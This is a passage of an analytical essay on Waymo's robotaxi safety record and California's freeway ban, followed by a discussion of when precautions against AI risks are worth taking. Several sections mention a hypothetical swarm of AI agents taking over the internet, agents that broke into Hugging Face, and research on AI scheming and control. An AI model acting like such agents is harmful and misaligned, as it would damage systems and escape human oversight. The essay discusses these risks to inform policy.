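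The institute's study isn't fully independent, since both the miles and the crash reports came from Waymo. Cruise showed that a company can leave out important information. But to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers', Waymo would have had to conceal about 140 crashes serious enough for a call to the police, beyond the 64 it reported. Most crashes involve another driver, who would have good reason to report the crash to an insurer.

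### What can make the figures misleading

The average human driver is not a very demanding comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not make a car "safe". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, wants the cars to be "magnitudes safer" than people before companies expand much further. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this seems to explain little of their safety advantage. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

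Empty cars make the injury figures look better. A robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside who could be hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the institute's count were empty. Only 6 of the 31 crashes involving empty cars caused more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. However, airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

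Empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If that share applied everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles it carried a rider, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to about 66%. That would be the better comparison for passengers who would otherwise have driven themselves. It is less suitable for those who would have taken a taxi, because human taxi drivers also travel without passengers.

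Whether Waymo's cars appear to crash more or less often than people can depend on how a crash is defined. California's utilities regulator counts any contact, however minor. Waymo reported 201 collisions to it for that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, about 50% more than the institute's figure of 4.06 for people. The institute judged that about 18% of Waymo's reported incidents were worth a call to the police. Applying that share to 6.0 gives roughly 1.1 per million miles, close to what the institute found for 2024.

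Crash totals are also misleading when a fleet is growing. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The headline, which translates as "Waymo tripled its robotaxi crashes in Los Angeles", is accurate, but crashes per mile fell. The robotaxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes during roughly the first nine months of 2026.

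Software changes can make a good safety record out of date. Waymo's published crash rate combines miles driven by every version of its software. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes in California, where Waymo drives about 2.6 million miles a week, there would be three or four such crashes a week instead of one or two. One such week would prove little, but after a month there would be about 14 crashes instead of 7, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. Yet that month would raise the published rate only from 0.67 to 0.70 injury crashes per million miles. Because an average over many years can hide a recent change, recent months should also be counted separately.

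Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show whether they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, as the company itself says. The institute's data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is a better comparison than the national figure of 1.09 because it covers the same cities, excludes freeways and counts every vehicle in a crash, as Waymo's figures do. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, but its category of serious injury or death contains only three crashes. Even if someone died in all three, that would be half the expected number. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so the difference could be luck.

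### California's freeway order

All these comparisons cover city streets. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and a year later the state took Waymo's cars off the freeways.

On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones, some after passing signs that the ramps were closed. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled thousands of cars in June, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. For a robotaxi, a recall can mean a software update or a new restriction on where it drives. Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips from the end of July.

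Citing the recall documents, Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesperson called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order will stand until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near the closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also suspended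 driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, each covering its whole fleet. One was over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and the other was over how they handle traffic that a person is directing by hand. Waymo had already corrected the second fault with new software. It had no permanent remedy for the first, so it is keeping its cars off freeways for now.

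The department had enough evidence to warn of an "imminent hazard" in construction zones, though not to say the same about Waymo's cars in general. It knew that the problem had come back after Waymo tried to fix it. None of the eleven incidents injured anyone, but that doesn't rule out a serious danger. If each incident had a 24% chance of hurting someone, all eleven would still pass without harm about 5% of the time. The true risk may be far lower.

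In 2016, Ng warned about construction workers' hand signals. Ten years later, Waymo had to recall all its cars because they did not reliably stay stopped for police hand signals. Ng had specified the place, the people at risk and the reason a car would fail, so engineers could have tested the warning at any time.

### How a safe average can hide a dangerous fault

Waymo's low crash rate and California's order are consistent. The crash figures stop in June and leave out freeways, so the autumn incidents could not have affected them. Those incidents would not have changed even a figure that included freeways, because driving through a construction zone without hitting anything is not a crash.

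The average would barely change even if someone were hurt. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year. If one in a hundred injured a worker, that would add one injury crash a year for a fleet that, by Waymo's estimate, has already avoided 841. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi could reasonably ignore that risk on city streets, but a road worker couldn't, because road workers stand where the software fails and get little benefit from its good driving elsewhere.

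Human mistakes are also more varied. A tired driver may miss a closure sign, but the next driver will probably see it. Waymo's cars share their software, so a sign that one car misreads may be misread by the others, and three of them entered the same closure near Burlingame. Shared software also means that one good correction can fix the problem in the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers.

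California's order suited this kind of problem because it took the cars off the roads where the fault had appeared and left them on city streets. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, banning the cars from all roads would itself have led to injuries.

### Tesla and the other operators

Nobody can say whether American robotaxis other than Waymo's are safer than human drivers. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Without mileage, researchers can't calculate a crash rate, so even a large number of crashes proves little.

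In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about 1.5 crashes over that distance and have none about 21% of the time. So even a record of no crashes would be weak evidence, and Tesla's claim depends on what it counts as "notable".

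The case against Tesla is not much better documented. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that robotaxi crashes in the federal reports have grown faster than the miles driven. The author is a pseudonymous critic of the company, and those reports don't include mileage. The article also covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla sells to ordinary drivers. Despite its name, it needs a person to watch the road, so its record is weak evidence about the safety of robotaxis. Its dangers are closer to those of Uber's test car, because people tend to stop paying attention when a machine does most of the driving.

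Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. About 35% of the incidents it reported were that serious, compared with 18% for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's car a likely main cause in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. These differences suggest that Cruise's cars drove worse, but they could also come from the streets Cruise used or from how it reported minor incidents. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had only ten crashes that serious, including those with a driver on board, which is too few to judge.

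### Which warnings have held up

The answers depend on the company and the type of road.

| Warning or promise | As of December 2026 | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis will injure more people per mile than human drivers do | Wrong so far | Waymo on city streets |
| | Unknown | Waymo on freeways; Tesla, Zoox and others |
| Robotaxis will kill more people per mile | Not settled, though early signs are good | Waymo on city streets |
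| Cars will misread roadworks and hand signals | Right | Waymo, with roadworks the main problem on freeways |
| Backup drivers will stop paying attention | Right in the worst case | Uber's test car in 2018 |
| A company will leave out damaging facts | Right | Cruise in 2023 |
| Robotaxis will replace most private cars by the mid-2020s | Wrong | Everywhere in the United States |

The general warning that "self-driving cars are dangerous" is therefore alarmist when applied to Waymo on the city streets where it has driven most. But a general assurance that self-driving cars are safe is just as poorly supported when applied to Tesla. Waymo's record also may not hold in the places it has expanded to. It now operates in 15 cities, but its published comparison covers five areas, none of which gets much snow.

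## Deciding whether to act now or wait

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways before any of them had hit a road worker. Whether an early step like that makes sense depends on how likely the harm is, how much of it the step would prevent, what drawbacks the step has, and what people could learn by waiting.

### How likely a harm has to be

Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Without it, the harm has a probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, so the expected loss is *pL*. The precaution prevents a share *e* of the loss, which leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. It is worth taking if its cost plus the remaining loss is less than the original expected loss:

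*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides gives *C* < *peL*, and dividing by *eL* gives the rule:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, above which the precaution is worth its cost. The 3.5% figure for the swine flu vaccine came from the same formula, with *e* equal to 1 because the calculation assumed a perfect vaccine.

Amodei's worry about a swarm of agents taking over the internet can serve as an example, with a loss of $300 billion. The costs and effects below are invented.

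| | Compulsory incident reporting | A long pause in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $150 million | $120 billion |
| Share of the loss prevented | 5% | 80% |
| Threshold probability | 1% | 50% |
| Expected saving if the harm has a 10% chance | $1.5 billion | $24 billion |

At a probability of 10%, incident reporting saves ten times what it costs, while the pause saves only a fifth of its cost, so someone can consistently support reporting and oppose the pause. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on what to do. Someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% should both support reporting and oppose this pause.

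The share of the loss that a precaution would prevent deserves as much debate as the probability of the harm. If some companies paused and their rivals carried on, the pause might prevent only 20% of the loss. The threshold probability for pausing would then be 200%, so the pause would not be worth its cost even if the harm were certain. The cost also has to include any harm that the precaution does, such as delaying medicines.

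### When acting now is premature

A probability above the threshold shows that a precaution is better than never acting, but waiting may be better still. Acting now is premature if two things are true:

- waiting would bring information that could change the decision;
- enough lead time would remain afterwards for the precaution to work.

The second condition is that the wait plus the time needed to put the precaution in place is less than the time until the harm.

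Suppose someone puts the chance of the internet takeover at 60%, which is above the threshold for the pause. Pausing now would prevent an expected loss of $144 billion at a cost of $120 billion, a net gain of $24 billion. But engineers could first spend a year testing agents on a sealed network. If the trial showed for certain whether the takeover was coming, companies would pause only if it was. They would then have a 60% chance of a net gain of $120 billion, for an expected gain of $72 billion. That is three times the gain from pausing now, provided that the takeover doesn't happen first. If a real takeover had more than a two-in-three chance of happening before a delayed pause could work, it would be better to pause immediately. With a less reliable trial, a smaller chance would be enough to justify pausing immediately.

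### Testing the Mars comparison

Ng compared dangerous AI to overpopulation on Mars, in effect claiming that it is too early to work on the problem. He was right about Mars, because there is little to study until people live there, and a colony would probably grow slowly enough for people to respond. Whether AI is similar depends largely on when advanced AI will arrive, and current forecasts differ by decades.

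The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It defined this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

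The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May. The survey asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

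Both forecasts have weaknesses. Lifland and his colleagues relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI. Lifland and his colleague Kokotajlo had also found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%.

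The panel may instead have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that during 2025 forecasters mostly moved their dates later, and that everyone who changed a date in early 2026 moved it earlier. Precautions should therefore allow for a wide range of dates.

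The table gives the latest year to start each of three precautions, based on invented lead times. In the last column, "hundreds of years" means 300 years from Ng's remark in 2015.

| Precaution and lead time | AI arrives at the end of 2027 | 2039 | 2050 | 2315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, 1 year | End of 2026 | 2038 | 2049 | 2314 |
| Law with trained inspectors, 3 years | End of 2024 | 2036 | 2047 | 2312 |
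| International treaty with checks, 10 years | End of 2017 | 2029 | 2040 | 2305 |

If Ng's old date is right, all three can wait. If advanced AI arrives in 2039, negotiators have about three years to learn more before they must start work on a treaty. If it arrives at the end of 2027, they should have started two years after Ng spoke, and only fast measures can still be ready in time. This is one reason people who expect advanced AI soon tend to favour a pause, which a company can begin within days. Lifland and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

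Even if advanced AI arrives, a catastrophe might come later or never. But agents have already caused smaller harm, and people could learn from reports of it now. The Mars comparison was a reasonable argument against costly precautions in 2015, when there was little to test. It no longer works against incident reporting, and it works against a treaty only for someone confident that advanced AI is well over ten years away.

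### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a drawback of waiting for information. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once they know, change has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of his best-known statement of the problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

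A precaution can take longer to put in place if the government waits, because companies build factories around the technology, customers come to depend on it, and the people who profit from it resist new rules. One that would take a year today might take five later.

Collingridge wanted people to keep control of technology by choosing kinds whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", which tends to rise with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. The data centres that train AI have most of these features, but a robotaxi's route map doesn't, and California could take Waymo off freeways without closing the rest of its service.

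The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that governments have done best when a technology caused harm in a familiar way, even if the technology itself was new. Self-driving cars cause harm in a familiar way, since everyone understands what a collision does. The article lists AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many different things that a rule for "AI" can easily apply to the wrong ones. It also finds that dangers from scientific research are easier to control than those from products already in use, partly because researchers form small networks and depend on public money. Similarly, only a few companies build the most advanced AI, but they fund it themselves and compete with one another.

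### Keeping options open

A company can withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy and the company can never get every copy back.

Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Publishing the weights now would bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and cause a $100 billion loss if it is dangerous. The expected benefit is $9.5 billion and the expected loss is $5 billion, so publishing looks worthwhile, with an expected net gain of $4.5 billion. But suppose the company could keep the model on its servers for a year, learn for certain whether it is safe, and publish it only if it is. The delay would cut the benefit to $8 billion, but the company would avoid the loss. Waiting would then be worth 95% of $8 billion, or $7.6 billion, which is $3.1 billion more than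 publishing now.

If the company could undo a mistake, so that a dangerous model would cost only $1 billion, publishing now would be worth $9.45 billion and waiting would be the worse choice. The gain from waiting comes from keeping the choice open, since publishing can't be undone. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. But precautions can also remove options. A rule that bankrupts small companies may leave the survivors without competitors even after the government repeals it, and people can die because a useful technology is delayed.

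### Weak and strong precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. The weaker one comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, since people rarely have full certainty about anything. It is compatible with the threshold formula but gives no way to estimate the probability.

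The stronger version comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Under it, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them all. For example, a government that rejects nuclear reactors as unproven and burns coal instead may cause more deaths than it prevents. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, and that radiation from the Chernobyl disaster will eventually kill about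 4,000. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For instance, they notice losses more than missed benefits and tend to trust whatever is natural.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a shift in the burden of proof, which makes companies research the risks of what they sell. This answers the charge that the principle causes paralysis by forbidding everything, because the duty falls on the company that wants to do something new. It would have helped with leaded petrol, which the government let companies sell while leaving the research to them. But people can still die while a company looks for proof, and some proof can't be obtained in advance. Robotaxis had to carry passengers for years to produce the mileage that now shows how safe they are.

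Another reply limits when the principle applies. Some versions use a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own the rule can be absurdly cautious. The encyclopedia gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5, depending on how things turn out. Maximin picks the first, even if there is a 99% chance that the choice is really between 7 and 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore use it only under four conditions:

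- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
- people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome;
- the threats are realistic.

Self-driving cars fail the first condition because crash data give usable probabilities. Extinction from AI meets the first and third conditions, but people disagree about whether it meets the fourth. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. Gardiner's version answers Sunstein's objection by giving definite advice in a narrow range of cases, but it is hard to show that AI is one of them.

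People who agree to be cautious can still disagree about which choice is cautious. The encyclopedia describes a dying lake that a chemical might save, with some harm to the animals that drink from it. Scientists don't know whether the lake will recover only with the chemical, recover without it, or die either way. Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome of adding the chemical is a dead lake and harmed animals. Under a rival rule, minimising later regret, they should add the chemical, because they would most regret failing to save a lake they could have saved.

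### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold formula divides by the loss, so the threshold falls as the loss grows. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80,000 trillion. A pause that cost $120 billion and prevented 80% of that loss would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above about 1 in 530,000. Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million is too low to justify it. Also counting a hundred future people for every person alive today lowers the threshold to about 1 in 53 million, which Ng's estimate exceeds.

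If the possible loss is large enough, then, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any expense. Philosophers call an extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use magic powers to save trillions of lives in return. The victim thinks the story is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep promising more lives until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

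The same arithmetic can support the opposite action. A pause might let a more careless rival take the lead and so make extinction slightly more likely. If the probabilities are around one in a million, nobody can tell whether this added risk outweighs the benefit of pausing.

Several rules could limit the problem, but each has a drawback. People could ignore any danger with a probability below a cut-off, such as 1 in a million, but the cut-off is arbitrary and small risks add up. A thousand separate dangers with a probability of 1 in 2 million each would all fall below it, although the chance of at least one happening is about 1 in 2,000. People could instead cap the size of the loss they consider. With a cap of a billion deaths, a disaster that killed everyone would count as no worse than one that killed an eighth of humanity.

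A third limit is to consider only threats with a plausible route to harm. The philosopher David Resnik similarly recommends "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious, and requires scientific arguments for their plausibility. This limit would rule out the mugger, but it would also have ruled out a warning about atomic bombs in 1930, eight years before the discovery of nuclear fission. That drawback seems easier to accept than those of the other limits, because a warning can qualify later when evidence appears, though that may be too late for a danger with a long lead time.

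Much of the argument about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Most of the median survey estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe were a few per cent, and anyone who accepts such figures can justify large precautions without counting future generations.

### What waiting for better cars would cost

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate the harm from delaying self-driving cars. They compared selling the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

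| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. It never led to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored.

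Very few of those lives depend on the first cars being 10% safer. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If such cars had done 5% of the driving that year, they would have saved about 185 of those people. Nearly all the benefit comes later, when much better cars do much of the driving, so the result depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. They found that waiting would save about as many lives if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they considered this implausible.

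Waymo's record casts some doubt on that judgment. Its cars became much safer than human drivers on city streets after driving, in total, less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. But Waymo learned on public roads, and its trouble with freeway roadworks emerged only after its cars began using freeways. Its experience supports introducing self-driving cars gradually and in small numbers more than it supports either selling them widely once they are 10% safer than human drivers or waiting a long time.

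The model is also not a forecast, because the user supplies the assumptions, including how fast the cars spread, how fast they improve and how much more people travel because of them (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Kalra's husband had co-founded a company that develops self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.

A stronger objection, from Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), is that nobody can tell early on whether a car is 10% safer. Deaths are too rare to show this over the one to three million miles that each robotaxi company was claiming at the time. A company could believe its cars were slightly safer when they were more dangerous. Even if total deaths fall, risk may shift from one group to another, for example if fewer passengers die but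 more pedestrians do. If early self-driving cars are worse than human drivers, today's road users bear the danger so that later ones can benefit.

Kalra and Groves accept part of this. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their conclusion that "a middle ground" may save the most lives, since the public may not accept cars that are only 10% safer. Kalra feared that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that a fixed standard may encourage companies to make cars only as safe as it requires.

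The exact number of lives is therefore doubtful, but the model's general point is sound. Delay is a precaution like any other, so the threshold formula should include the harm it causes. For self-driving cars, that harm includes the deaths human drivers cause in the meantime.

### From monitoring to prohibition

Governments and companies have many options between carrying on as before and banning a technology. The responses below run roughly from the cheapest and easiest to reverse to the most expensive. A response with a higher threshold probability needs stronger evidence to justify it.

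Each response should be judged by what it adds to those already in place. If incident reporting has already removed 5% of the $300 billion loss in the first example, only $285 billion remains for the pause to reduce, and the pause's threshold rises from 50% to about 53%. A government doesn't have to try every response in order, since a close danger may leave time for only the fastest. Whoever imposes a restriction should state in advance what evidence would end it, as California did in its freeway order.

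| Response | Example | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Count crashes, miles and AI incidents | A plausible account of how the harm could happen |
| Research and trials | Test agents on a sealed network | A step towards the harm that engineers can test safely |
| Compulsory reporting and inspection | Make every robotaxi company publish its mileage | Early signs of harm, or important records that outsiders cannot see |
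| Safety conditions | Require live monitoring during hacking tests | Incidents that the condition would probably have prevented |
| Limits on a place or use | Keep robotaxis off freeways | A serious fault that remains after attempts to fix it |
| Temporary pause | Stop training more capable models until they pass a stated test | A good chance of severe harm before milder measures could work, and a plan for using the time |
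| Prohibition | Ban a whole type of system | Strong evidence that the harm would outweigh the benefits, that milder measures would fail and that governments could enforce the ban |

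## Weighing uncertain future harms against present ones

Every precaution against a future danger, even simple monitoring, takes staff and money that could go to people AI has already harmed. Critics of extinction warnings use this fact in what is known as the distraction argument:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes them away from people whom AI is harming now.
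3. The future harm is too uncertain to justify that.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made the argument in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, within days of the 2023 pause letter. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms".

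Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a fuller version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They accept that AI could conceivably cause extinction and that some research on this should continue. But they object to making the risk a "global priority", because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't consider every risk at once. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the argument doesn't come only from the industry's critics.

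### The present harms they mean

A present harm is already happening and people can document it, while a speculative harm is inferred from trends, experiments or argument. Gebru and her co-authors list three kinds of present harm: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread prejudice and make public information less reliable, and power becomes concentrated among a few people. They are concerned about people such as workers traumatised by filtering AI output, artists whose work companies have used, and immigrants who face automated border controls. Richards and colleagues add mass surveillance, biased decision-making and manipulation.

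Some of these harms are better documented than others. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) cites a well-known case from 2019, in which a health algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for care. Silva also lists several papers that found safety measures harming racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. One is a 2025 conference paper on alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its makers intend. But the warning by Richards and colleagues about economic disruption from automation is partly a forecast, and needs the same scrutiny as a forecast of extinction.

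The hackers who used Claude to attack about thirty organisations in 2025 also caused present harm, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People worried about loss of control had warned of such incidents. Speculative harms can become present ones, so the distinction doesn't neatly separate the two camps.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second premise on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential risk. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real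 headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups saw different content in the same tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. "Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance, after accounting for the number of tests.

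| Rating | First result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any such effect is probably small.

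The experiments measured what people felt just after reading a few headlines, so they don't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly concludes that the result counts against the claim that individuals are distracted, but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

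Warning about extinction may not be a good way to win attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the message was about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

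### Lawmakers, researchers and funders

Nobody seems to have measured how legislators divide their time between the two kinds of harm, but the laws they pass give some indication. American states enacted 144 laws on AI in 2025, according to MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and two with the safety of the most advanced models. California and New York passed those two, and both also passed laws that year on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners.

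The pattern continued in 2026. Brennen (2026) counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, including 14 on companion chatbots and similar products. Only Illinois was close to enacting a new safety law for advanced models. These counts make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has taken over state legislatures, though they don't show how many hearings each bill took, and a difficult bill can take more than ten easy ones combined.

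Brennen reports the "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, including a Colorado law that legislators cut back heavily. But he mentions pressure from the Trump administration, not talk of extinction, as a likely influence on what states passed. Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and listed child safety among the subjects states could still regulate.

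The evidence from research is more mixed. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers on AI ethics, the field that studies most of the present harms, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at 5% to 7% of the total. Silva argues that safety now overshadows ethics, and the share of ethics papers at the technical conferences fell to 4.2%. Overall, though, ethics research grew about as fast as the conferences did. It might have grown faster without the safety boom, but the counts can't show whether it would have.

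Very little of the safety research was about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most safety papers were about understanding models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. But conference papers are an incomplete record, since safety researchers often publish elsewhere.

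Silva's better evidence that concern about future harms distracts from present ones comes from AI companies' published safety frameworks, which specify the dangers that will trigger extra safeguards. Most list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A company's safety staff will tend to test for the dangers on its list.

Funders of work on AI's present harms kept supporting it after the risk of human extinction from AI became a popular subject. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous largest grant. That November, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan such grants months ahead, so these examples rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not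 a slower decline.

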